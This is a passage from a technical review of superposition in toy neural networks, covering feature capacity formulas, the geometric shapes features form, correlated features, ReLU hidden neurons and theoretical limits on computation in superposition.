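(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

This loss has the same two terms as the linear model's, but kurtosis multiplies only the feature benefit term. Sparser features have higher kurtosis, which raises the loss from leaving a feature out but not the loss from interference.

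To find the best allocation, Scherlis and colleagues measure how much of a hidden dimension each feature occupies:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so D_i is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair of equal lengths. The total over all features cannot exceed m. (Scherlis and colleagues call D_i capacity, and Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality.)

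The loss can be written in terms of the D_i and the lengths alone. Once each length has its best value, a small increase in D_i reduces the loss at the rate

2 [ (κ − 1)v_i / ((κ − 3)D_i + 2) ]²

If κ is above 3, this rate falls as D_i grows. The first part of a dimension given to a feature is then worth more than the last, so the model can do better by splitting dimensions among several features. If κ is below 3, the rate rises as D_i grows, so any feature worth part of a dimension is worth a whole one. The model then stores the m most important features and drops the rest. At κ = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, the rate is constant.

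Even when the kurtosis κ is high, an important feature gets a whole dimension if the last fraction of that dimension is worth more to it than a first fraction would be to another feature. Features share dimensions only if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ depends on the total number of dimensions available. The upper limit is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower one, so the range widens as features become sparser.

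If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are drawn uniformly from an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 for an antipodal pair, but the models differ too much for one result to confirm the other. In the kurtosis model, features can be positive or negative, the target is a sum of squares, and the network has no ReLU to remove negative interference.

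Scherlis and colleagues analyzed six features in three dimensions, where five features have importance 1 and the sixth varies. At p = 0.1, their formulas imply that the model drops the sixth feature when its importance is below 0.18 and gives it a full dimension when its importance is above 2.1. At p = 0.01, these thresholds are 0.02 and 2.5. Their trained models gave similar results.

They also trained Anthropic's model and their own with the square, the ReLU and the GeLU (a smooth function similar to the ReLU) as activation functions. In their own model, D_i rose gradually from 0 to 1 as a sparse feature became more important. In Anthropic's, D_i stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because of antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, but not in five, a feature in Anthropic's model shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any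 other. Higher sparsity leads to more sharing in all these models, but the range of importances over which features share therefore depends on the task, the activation function and the ratio of n to m.

### From partial to full storage

With thousands of features, whether the model stores or drops a feature depends on the combined interference from many other features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained Anthropic's model with 10,000 equally important features and varied the number of dimensions. Their feature values ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies the loss by four but does not change which arrangement is best.

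In narrow models, the features split into two groups, although all had the same importance and the same probability of being active. The model stored one group with directions of substantial length and gave the other directions of nearly zero length. The biases split in the same way. The stored group grew with the model's width until it included every feature, and beyond that width all lengths and biases were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues call these phases partial and full representation.

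They measure the number of stored features by

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

which equals the size of the stored group when its members have equal lengths and the rest have length zero. In every trained model they plot, r was greater than m, so even partial representation involved superposition. They explain this with an antipodal pair. Starting from m features at right angles, adding one more opposite an existing feature removes an error of order p and adds one of order p². For rare independent features, storing exactly m is therefore never the best solution.

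Each feature is still either stored or dropped, as in the two-feature diagrams. But the fraction of features that the model stores, r/n, rises continuously to 1 as the width grows, so Guo and colleagues describe the transition as continuous.

To predict where it occurs, they assume that all stored features have the same length and bias, and that their directions overlap as little as a tight frame allows. They treat the interference on each readout as normally distributed noise. For values between 0 and 1, dropping a feature costs about p/3. When many features are active, but far fewer than there are dimensions, the cost per feature of storing all n is about

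(p²n / 6m) ln(1/p)

The two costs are equal at m = ½pn ln(1/p). The transition comes at twice that width, because each additional feature also adds noise to the readouts of all the others:

m* ≈ pn ln(1/p)

The formula has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound that Elhage and colleagues applied to the toy model, but with a definite constant. The bound limits how many features a decoder can recover, whereas m* is the width at which storing all the features gives the lowest average error.

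With 50 of the 10,000 features active on average, the formula gives a width of 265 dimensions. Guo and colleagues report that their trained models represent all the features once the width reaches 350 dimensions, which is about 29 features per dimension. Their full numerical calculation follows the measured boundary more closely than the simplified formula does across a range of sparsities.

The constant in the simplified formula is less reliable than the formula's dependence on p and n. When the values of active features vary more around the same mean, the formula predicts a higher m*, but the trained models reached full representation at a lower width. The numerical calculation correctly predicts this decrease.

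When the width m is well below m*, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of active features and changes little with m. When m is well above m*, most of the loss comes from interference, and the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m and grows approximately with the square of the number of active features.

In the full phase, the trained models had a slightly lower loss than predicted. To find out why, Guo and colleagues measured the overlaps in a variant that forces all directions to have equal length. The variance of the overlaps was already as small as possible, but at larger widths the interference was lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a normal distribution has. A ReLU with a negative bias lets through only large positive interference, so training had lowered the loss further by making such interference rarer.

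In one extreme case in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the model appears to store all 160 features in 20 dimensions, with p = 0.01. Every feature had a D_i of about 0.08, below the study's threshold of 0.1 for a possibly dropped feature, yet the reconstruction loss was low. Low D_i values are expected here because 160 features sharing 20 dimensions equally can each have a D_i of at most 0.125. The formula for m* also predicts full storage, since it gives a width of only about 7, but this case averages 1.6 active features, which is outside the formula's intended range.

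Guo and colleagues also varied how often different features were active, with probabilities that declined as a power of the feature's rank. The model then stored frequent features first and the rarest last. It needed more dimensions to represent every feature than it did with equal probabilities and the same average number of active features, but its loss was lower. Frequent features occupied more of the space and received less interference, so their biases didn't need to be as negative.

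## The arrangements trained models settle into

Thirty dimensions can hold 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs, as one large group in which every feature overlaps slightly with every other, or as a mixture of smaller groups. When Anthropic trained its model on features that were all equally important and equally rare, the features repeatedly formed a few regular shapes, including pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

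### The share of a dimension each feature takes

To see how features divide up the hidden space, Elhage and colleagues used D_i, the share of a dimension that each feature occupies. They write it as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how far all the features, including i itself, extend along the same direction. Multiplying the numerator and the denominator by ‖W_i‖² gives the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues.

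If all directions have length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the squared overlaps with the other features.

| Arrangement | Dimensions used | Overlaps of one feature with the others | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 1/(1 + 3/2) = 2/5 |

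In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, because the features in each shape form a tight frame and share the dimensions equally.

The sum of all D_i is at most m. Fred Zhang, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, connects this limit to the leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra. For any direction u, feature i contributes some fraction of the total Σ_j (W_j · u)². Its leverage score is the largest such fraction over all directions, and these scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. D_i is feature i's fraction along the direction Ŵ_i, so it cannot exceed that feature's leverage score.

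Scherlis and colleagues prove the same limit in another way and show when the sum reaches m. The stored features must fall into groups, called blocks, that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each block must form a tight frame in its own subspace. A feature with a dimension to itself is a block with one member.

D_i does not depend on the signs of the overlaps. Two features of equal length that point in the same direction, as in McGrath's "confused" solution, each have a D_i of 1/2. So do the features in an antipodal pair, but the ReLU can separate only the antipodal pair. D_i therefore measures how features share space, but gives little information about how well a decoder can recover them. Shi and colleagues measure recovery separately, as the number of recoverable features per dimension.

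### 400 equal features in 30 dimensions

In their main experiment on geometry, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The squared lengths of a model's feature directions add up to roughly the number of features it stores, and dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

As sparsity varied, the number of dimensions per feature stayed close to 1 over one range and close to 1/2 over a second, wide range. At 1/2, the model stored about 60 features as antipodal pairs. Sixty is the most that 30 dimensions can hold without any two features having a positive dot product, which helps to explain the plateau.

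When all features are equally important and always active, the loss is the same for any 30-dimensional projection of the inputs, so training does not favor individual features. The model keeps 30 arbitrary mixtures of the 400 features rather than giving 30 features a dimension each. This is consistent with the plateau at 1 because the squared lengths still add up to 30, an average of only 0.075 per feature.

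The values of D_i for individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. The first four match the shapes in the table, and dropped features have a value of 0. The value 3/8 came from square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions and look like a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. A cube would also give 3/8, so the fraction alone does not identify the shape. Elhage and colleagues therefore also drew graphs connecting features whose directions were not orthogonal.

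"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that the exact numbers of features and dimensions hardly mattered as long as features far outnumbered dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of stored features. Coauthors Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later added that the shapes were often cleaner when more features had to fit in the space and when training lasted longer. Wu and Mossing's replication included the plot of D_i, the fraction of a dimension devoted to feature i.

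### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how to place electrons on a sphere so that their mutual repulsion has the least energy. Elhage and colleagues derive the connection from the loss on inputs with one active feature. If the number of stored features is fixed, their directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, the only part of that loss that still depends on the arrangement is proportional to

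Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

Each feature direction is a point on a sphere in m dimensions, and only points less than 90 degrees apart add to the sum.

The analogy is loose because real electrons repel each other at every distance, while two feature directions add to the sum only when the angle between them is below 90 degrees. The sum is zero for a tetrahedron, an octahedron, and even a distorted tetrahedron, as long as no angle between its directions falls below 90 degrees. Inputs with several active features must therefore help determine which of these shapes has the lowest loss.

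The Thomson solution for five points in three dimensions is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. The line through the poles is orthogonal to the triangle, so the triangle's features each have a D_i of 2/3 and the poles each have 1/2, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. This explains why Elhage and colleagues found no cluster at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. A pentagonal bipyramid similarly consists of five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, and an octahedron is three antipodal pairs. Geometers call such a combination of orthogonal shapes a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in many dimensions are often tegum products of pieces with one, two or three dimensions, which would explain why familiar solids appear in a 30-dimensional space.

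Small blocks also limit how many other features can interfere with each one. If 60 unit-length features form a tight frame in 30 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1, whether the features form 30 pairs or one large block. In a pair, all of the overlap is with one partner. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, that partner is active on only 5 per cent of the inputs where the feature itself is active. In a block of 60, at least one of the other 59 is active on about 95 per cent of those inputs, although each overlap is much smaller. The large block must also contain some positive overlaps, while the pairs have none.

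*Spectral Superposition* (2026) studies the same structure through eigenspaces, here the subspaces that groups of features share. The Gram matrix lists the overlap between each pair of features, while eigenspaces describe the whole arrangement. That description does not depend on how the features are ordered or how the hidden space is rotated.

### When one feature is rarer than the rest

Natural features differ in frequency and importance. To test the effect of changing how often one feature is active, Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features in a plane. Four were active with probability 0.05, and the researchers varied the probability of the fifth.

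When all five features were equally frequent, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Making the fifth feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it, and making it less frequent drew them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model stopped representing it, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs. The loss curves for the two arrangements cross at this point.

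The errors given earlier for single active features would put the crossing much later. The pentagon has a mean squared error of about 0.016 on each such input. The two pairs have no error unless the dropped fifth feature is active, in which case the error is 1/3. On these figures, the pairs have the lower average error only when the fifth feature is at least five times rarer than the others. At p = 0.05, however, inputs with two active features are common enough to matter, and the pentagon often reconstructs them badly.

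Gradient descent had trouble moving from one shape to the other. Elhage and colleagues had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, and they found models with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than models with three. A model trained only once may therefore have a shape that isn't the best for its data.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features

The experiments so far used independent features. Elhage and colleagues created correlated features by making all the features in a set active on the same inputs, with independent values. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature was active on any input.

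When two correlated pairs of features shared a plane, the members of each pair ended up at right angles, and each feature lay opposite one from the other pair. When the two pairs were anticorrelated, the members of each pair ended up opposite each other. Three correlated pairs left too little room in the plane for right angles, so the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side.

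A calculation for two features that must share one dimension shows why. Suppose they are always active together, with values a and b drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Storing one and returning zero for the other gives a total mean squared error of 1/3 whenever they are active. Storing them as an antipodal pair also gives 1/3, because they interfere every time. If both have the same direction, with squared length 1/2, each output is (a + b)/2 and the total error is 1/12. An antipodal pair has no error if its two features are never active together.

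Merging the features in this way keeps their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards their difference. Elhage and colleagues found that the three correlated pairs merged one after another as the features became more frequent:

| Probability that a pair is active | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
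| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

Larger models also gave correlated features nearly orthogonal directions. When two sets of ten correlated features shared ten dimensions, the overlaps were between the sets, not within them. On inputs that activate only one set, such a model has almost no superposition. Elhage and colleagues say this could justify simpler methods of analysis on narrow kinds of input, but they do not think it would support safety claims about everything a network might do.

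Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the class directions of ten models trained separately on the same kind of data, by correlating their tables of pairwise cosine similarities. With 30 classes in ten dimensions, the average correlation between two models was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.26 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.88 for inputs with what the paper calls global correlation. So when features are independent, the same kind of shape may recur across models, while which features become neighbours depends largely on chance during training.

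### When interference helps

In these experiments, correlated features ended up at right angles wherever there was room. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports a different pattern for words in real text. The ReLU output model was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop-words such as "the", appeared in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. The true features were therefore known, but their correlations came from real text.

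The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main components. The circle reflects how often the months appear together; January appears more often with February and December than with August. No two months had orthogonal directions, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". In a passage that names all twelve months, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

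For rarer words, the model used both this help from context and the ReLU, which filtered out false readings. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² near zero when each appeared alone in the input, but above 0.5 on real passages. In 81 per cent of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough to reach an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

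According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Anthropic's correlated pairs behaved differently because every principal component of that synthetic data carried a substantial part of the variance, so projecting it onto fewer dimensions could only merge the members of a pair. In text, a few components capture much of the variation, and projecting onto them keeps related words distinct.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours a projection onto m dimensions over filtering with a ReLU. The projection needs a total squared length of only m, while filtering needs a squared length of about 1 for every stored feature. In the experiments, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions and less clearly at 800, but adding weight decay at 800 restored the clusters.

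The geometry also changed at different widths for different words. As the model got wider, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered structure. The paper gives no general rule for when filtering or help from context dominates. Its model also represents only whether a word occurs, which is much less than a language model represents.

A circle can also arise without superposition. Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, need the sine and cosine of an angle to compute their answers. Plotting the two against each other gives a circle even though no two inputs are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls these value-coding features and suggests telling the two cases apart by checking whether neighbouring features tend to occur together.

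### Jumps during training

The shapes often appear suddenly. Elhage and colleagues followed the D_i of every feature in a model that ended up with only antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another, and some swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspect that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps. McGrath suggested in his comment that if the loss has two separate minima, as he found for two features in one dimension, features may hop between them.

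When a model had to represent six features in three dimensions, and the features formed two correlated sets of three, training went through distinct stages. The model first learned a linear solution resembling principal component analysis. It usually ended with the features at the corners of an octahedron, with opposite corners belonging to different sets, though the path there varied between runs.

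Chen and colleagues analysed such transitions for models with two hidden dimensions and one active feature per input. They derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Training slows down near such points, which produces a plateau in the loss. With six features, a hexagon that stores all six has a loss of 0.0482, compared with 0.0687 for the pentagon that drops one. (Elhage and colleagues say that their models would not arrange six independent features as a hexagon, but their inputs could have several active features.)

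The two polygons also differ in complexity, which Chen and colleagues measure by the local learning coefficient, λ. For these two shapes, λ is half the number of independent parameter changes that affect the loss. The model has 12 weights and six biases, and rotating all the directions together doesn't affect the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such changes and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, small changes to the dropped feature's two weights and its negative bias don't affect the loss either, so it has 14 such changes and a λ of 7.

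In Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to parameter settings given the data, the more probable shape after N training examples is roughly the one with the smaller value of

N L + λ log N

where L is the loss. With few examples the complexity term can decide in favour of the pentagon. As N grows, the first term grows faster and the hexagon takes over.

Chen and colleagues report that ordinary training followed a similar sequence, from simple shapes with high loss to complex ones with low loss. Each sudden fall in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies every jump during training. Gradient descent does not choose parameters by their Bayesian probability, so the matching order is only suggestive evidence for this.

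### How far the shapes depend on the toy model

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to their model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the shapes and the training jumps would.

Changing the task can remove the small shapes. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, which computes a weighted sum of squares, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. They explain that small blocks restrict how the model can divide its space, because the D_i in each block must add up to a whole number of dimensions, but allow the lengths in each block to be rescaled separately. A large block lets the model divide the space freely, but each feature's squared length must then be proportional to its D_i. The best solution for the sum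 of squares already has that proportion, so this constraint does not increase the loss. Anthropic's model seems to reach a lower loss when the lengths are less constrained.

The difference matters for interpretability because the hidden space of a layer with many small blocks can be rotated so that each axis mixes only a few features, whereas in one large block every axis mixes many.

The arrangement also depends on the loss function. Without a penalty for false readings on absent features, 100 directions could sit side by side around a circle, as in the earlier example.

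Model size may matter most, because the exact position of each direction hardly affects the loss when there are many interchangeable features. *The Persian Rug* solves the model for this case by treating interference as random noise, and finds that the loss depends on the overall statistics of the weights. The paper also presents a weight matrix built by hand with the required symmetries. Its entries form a carpet-like pattern that trained weights lack, yet its loss matched that of the trained models. Very different arrangements can therefore work equally well in a large model, at least when the features are interchangeable. The paper leaves correlated features, which it describes as likely in real data, for future work.

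## When the hidden neurons apply a ReLU themselves

In the ReLU output model, the hidden layer only adds up feature directions, and its axes have no special meaning. Many layers in real networks apply an activation function to each hidden unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a model with a ReLU in the middle as well as at the end:

h = ReLU(Wx)
x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden layer in this model has neurons in the strict sense, because its ReLU acts on each axis of the hidden space separately. This ReLU also lets the layer compute new features from the ones it receives.

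### Why features align with neurons

Rotating all the feature directions together made no difference in the ReLU output model, but it matters when the hidden neurons apply a ReLU. In the earlier example, a 45-degree rotation spread two features over two units, with W₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and W₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the hidden ReLU replaces the negative entry with zero and leaves (0, 0.71). The readouts for features 1 and 2 are then both 0.5, so they don't indicate which feature was present. If each feature has its own axis instead, no hidden value is negative and the ReLU changes nothing.

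An antipodal pair cannot share a single neuron. With W = [1, −1], the hidden value is negative when feature 2 is active alone, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Features that share neurons therefore need different arrangements from those in the earlier model.

Elhage and colleagues trained this model with ten features, five neurons and importances of 0.75^i. Such small models were hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. Typical solutions often resembled the best one.

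| Probability p that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 5 neurons for 8 features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | none | 5 neurons for 10 features | 10 |

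Single-feature and polysemantic neurons can thus exist in the same layer. In the second row, the three most important features each keep their own neuron and the next three share two. Elhage and colleagues describe the shared part as a kind of binary code, in which two features are antipodal and the third is orthogonal to both. For example, suppose the three directions are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When one feature is active alone with value 1, the hidden ReLU turns its direction into (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1) respectively, which are the three nonzero on/off patterns that two neurons can form. With an output bias of −1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two, the model then returns the active feature correctly.

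In the sparsest case, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. Suppose each feature has weight 1 on both of its neurons and every output bias is −1. When one feature is active, its output is 2 − 1 = 1. A feature that shares one neuron with it has output 1 − 1 = 0, and a feature that shares none would have output −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. But if the feature on neurons 1 and 2 and the feature on neurons 3 and 4 are both active, all six pairs among those four neurons have output 1, so four absent features appear present. At p = 0.04, about 6 per cent of inputs have two or more active features.

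In this pair code no weight is negative, so the hidden ReLU never acts. That points to a flaw in the model. Its task is to copy the input, and a hidden ReLU only makes copying harder. Elhage and colleagues found that when they gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive. For a large enough bias c,

ReLU(z + c) − c = z

and the next layer can subtract c, which leaves a linear hidden layer. Without hidden biases, a model with enough features imitates one by averaging over many of them. Elhage and colleagues considered this a significant mark against the model and turned to a task that requires the hidden ReLU.

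### Computing absolute values

In the new task, active features take values between −1 and 1, and the network must return the absolute value of each. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. The network has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

A network trained on three features with six neurons learned this solution, using two neurons for each feature. Elhage and colleagues then trained a network on 100 features, with importances 0.8^i, but gave it only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none shared neurons.

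At p = 1 and p = 0.3, each neuron represented one feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At p = 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance, and at p = 0.001, all neurons were highly polysemantic. The network still approximated the absolute values usefully, so it was computing with shared neurons as well as storing features in them. The size of the benefit is unclear because changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different sparsities are not comparable.

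Many of the shared neurons had one large input weight and several smaller ones. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning, and would miss the other meanings that appear in its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

They also worked out most of the mechanism in one network with a limited amount of sharing. Consider a neuron that handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), either feature produces a false reading as large as the correct one. The trained network used unequal weights, for which Elhage and colleagues give the example of input weights (2, −1/2) and output weights (1/2, 2):

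| Active feature | Neuron's activation | Contribution to output 1 | Contribution to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Each feature still contributes the right amount to its own output. Feature 2 now adds very little error to output 1, but feature 1 adds a large error to output 2. A second neuron cancels this error by lowering output 2 whenever x₁ is positive. In the example, a contribution of −4 or lower brings output 2 to zero or below, and the final ReLU sets any negative value to zero.

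Two neurons could handle these two halves of the features without sharing, so the arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also serves another purpose. Elhage and colleagues also left a few weights unexplained, though they believed these acted as small conditional biases.

### How a bias of −1 detects pairs

A hidden bias can do more than remove interference. For features that are either 0 or 1,

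ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes a new feature, the logical AND of the other two. In a language model, for instance, a neuron of this kind could combine "this text is in French" with "this text is a contract".

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) ask how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among n features. Using one neuron per pair would take n(n − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. Their construction uses far fewer when only a few features are active at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are on. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, they average the activations of all the neurons that receive both.

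Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each receives any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then receive both feature 1 and feature 2, and the readout for this pair is the average of their outputs. If only these two features are on, all 25 neurons output 1, so the readout is 1. If only features 1 and 7 are on, only the neurons that also receive feature 7 fire, about one in 20, so the readout averages 0.05 instead of 0. If only features 7 and 8 are on, it averages 0.0025.

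For some pairs the overlap is much worse than this, and a guarantee has to cover every pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸ n/ε² is enough to bring every error below ε. This is far less than n² for large enough n, but n may have to be very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸ n alone is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, using base-2 logarithms. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, only 20 times as many, and this comparison leaves out the factor of 1/ε² and the constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

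This construction assumes that the inputs arrive on separate axes. If they are already in superposition, the layer must read them through their overlapping directions, and the width in the theorem rises to order √n/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives n^(2/3) for this case.) When several such layers run in a row, small errors can grow from one layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push the readouts back toward 0 and 1. They estimate that, with these corrections, a network of width m can imitate a sparse logical circuit with about m^1.5 features in each layer, again apart from logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

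Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer makes every pairwise AND readable even with random normal weights and zero biases. The readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When both features are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger activations, so the difference is positive. When one feature is off, the difference averages out to zero.

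A linear probe may therefore find "French and contract" in a layer even though training never taught the network to compute that combination and no later layer uses it. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers need other evidence, such as a change in the output when they change the feature.

### Computing takes more room than storing

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if the number active at once is fixed. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that the limit on computing features is much lower. In one of its tasks, the network receives sparse on/off inputs and must compute n ANDs from a specified list. For example, the first output might be the AND of inputs 3 and 8, and the second the AND of inputs 1 and 5. The same architecture must work for every such list, and only its parameters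 can change.

Their lower bound comes from counting. The n outputs can appear in n! different orders, and each order is a different function. The parameters must distinguish between these functions, which takes at least log₂ n! bits, or roughly n log₂ n. If the network consists of a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, it has on the order of m² bits in total. Hence

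m ≥ C √(n log n)

for some constant C, and a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features. For example, a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 8 bits per weight contains enough information to specify the order of about 460,000 outputs. This is a ceiling from counting alone, and a working network may fall well below it. The argument makes no use of the activation function, and a version of it still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a limited share of inputs.

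Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the bound, with order √n log n neurons when at most two inputs are active. For inputs that appear in few outputs, they assign each output a random set of neurons. The output's two inputs each feed that set with weight 1, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons at zero unless both inputs are on. The next step averages over the set, and thresholding then removes the errors completely, so any number of these layers can be stacked. Inputs that appear in many outputs would activate too many sets and need a different code. Allowing k active inputs instead of two multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log n, where k·2ᵏ is 10,240 at k = 10.

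Hänni and colleagues make all n(n − 1)/2 ANDs readable with about √n neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the lower bound, because the bound applies to a different task. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Selecting particular ANDs requires readout weights, which aren't included in the count of hidden neurons.

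The bound therefore applies to an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, and a single function may need a much smaller network. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest limits depend on ordered outputs and may be too strict when the order doesn't matter. Their results also cover only on/off features, whereas many features in real networks probably have graded values.

### The dispute over compressed computation

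These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Adler and Shavit say that later work with Dan Alistarh found their scheme, which assigns one set of neurons to each output, in small networks trained by gradient descent. Evidence from another trained example is harder to interpret.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced a network with 50 ReLU neurons that appeared to compute 100 functions, ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. If each neuron handles only one feature, the network can compute 50 of these functions exactly and ignore the rest. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so this naive solution averages 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100 features. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more functions than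 it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first placed the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then carried this input past the neurons and added it to their output. Random directions are not exactly orthogonal, so each feature read from the residual connection contained traces of the others. The neurons had to correct for these traces as well as compute the ReLU, which made their real target

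y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is the identity minus the Gram matrix of the random directions. The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixture also returned to the naive loss as soon as they continued training it without the mixture. The mixture therefore did more than help training find a good solution. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose. The weights fit the same explanation, since the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 strongest directions of the mixture.

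The account is incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs, without error bars. Still, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is strong evidence that the original loss did not show computation in superposition.

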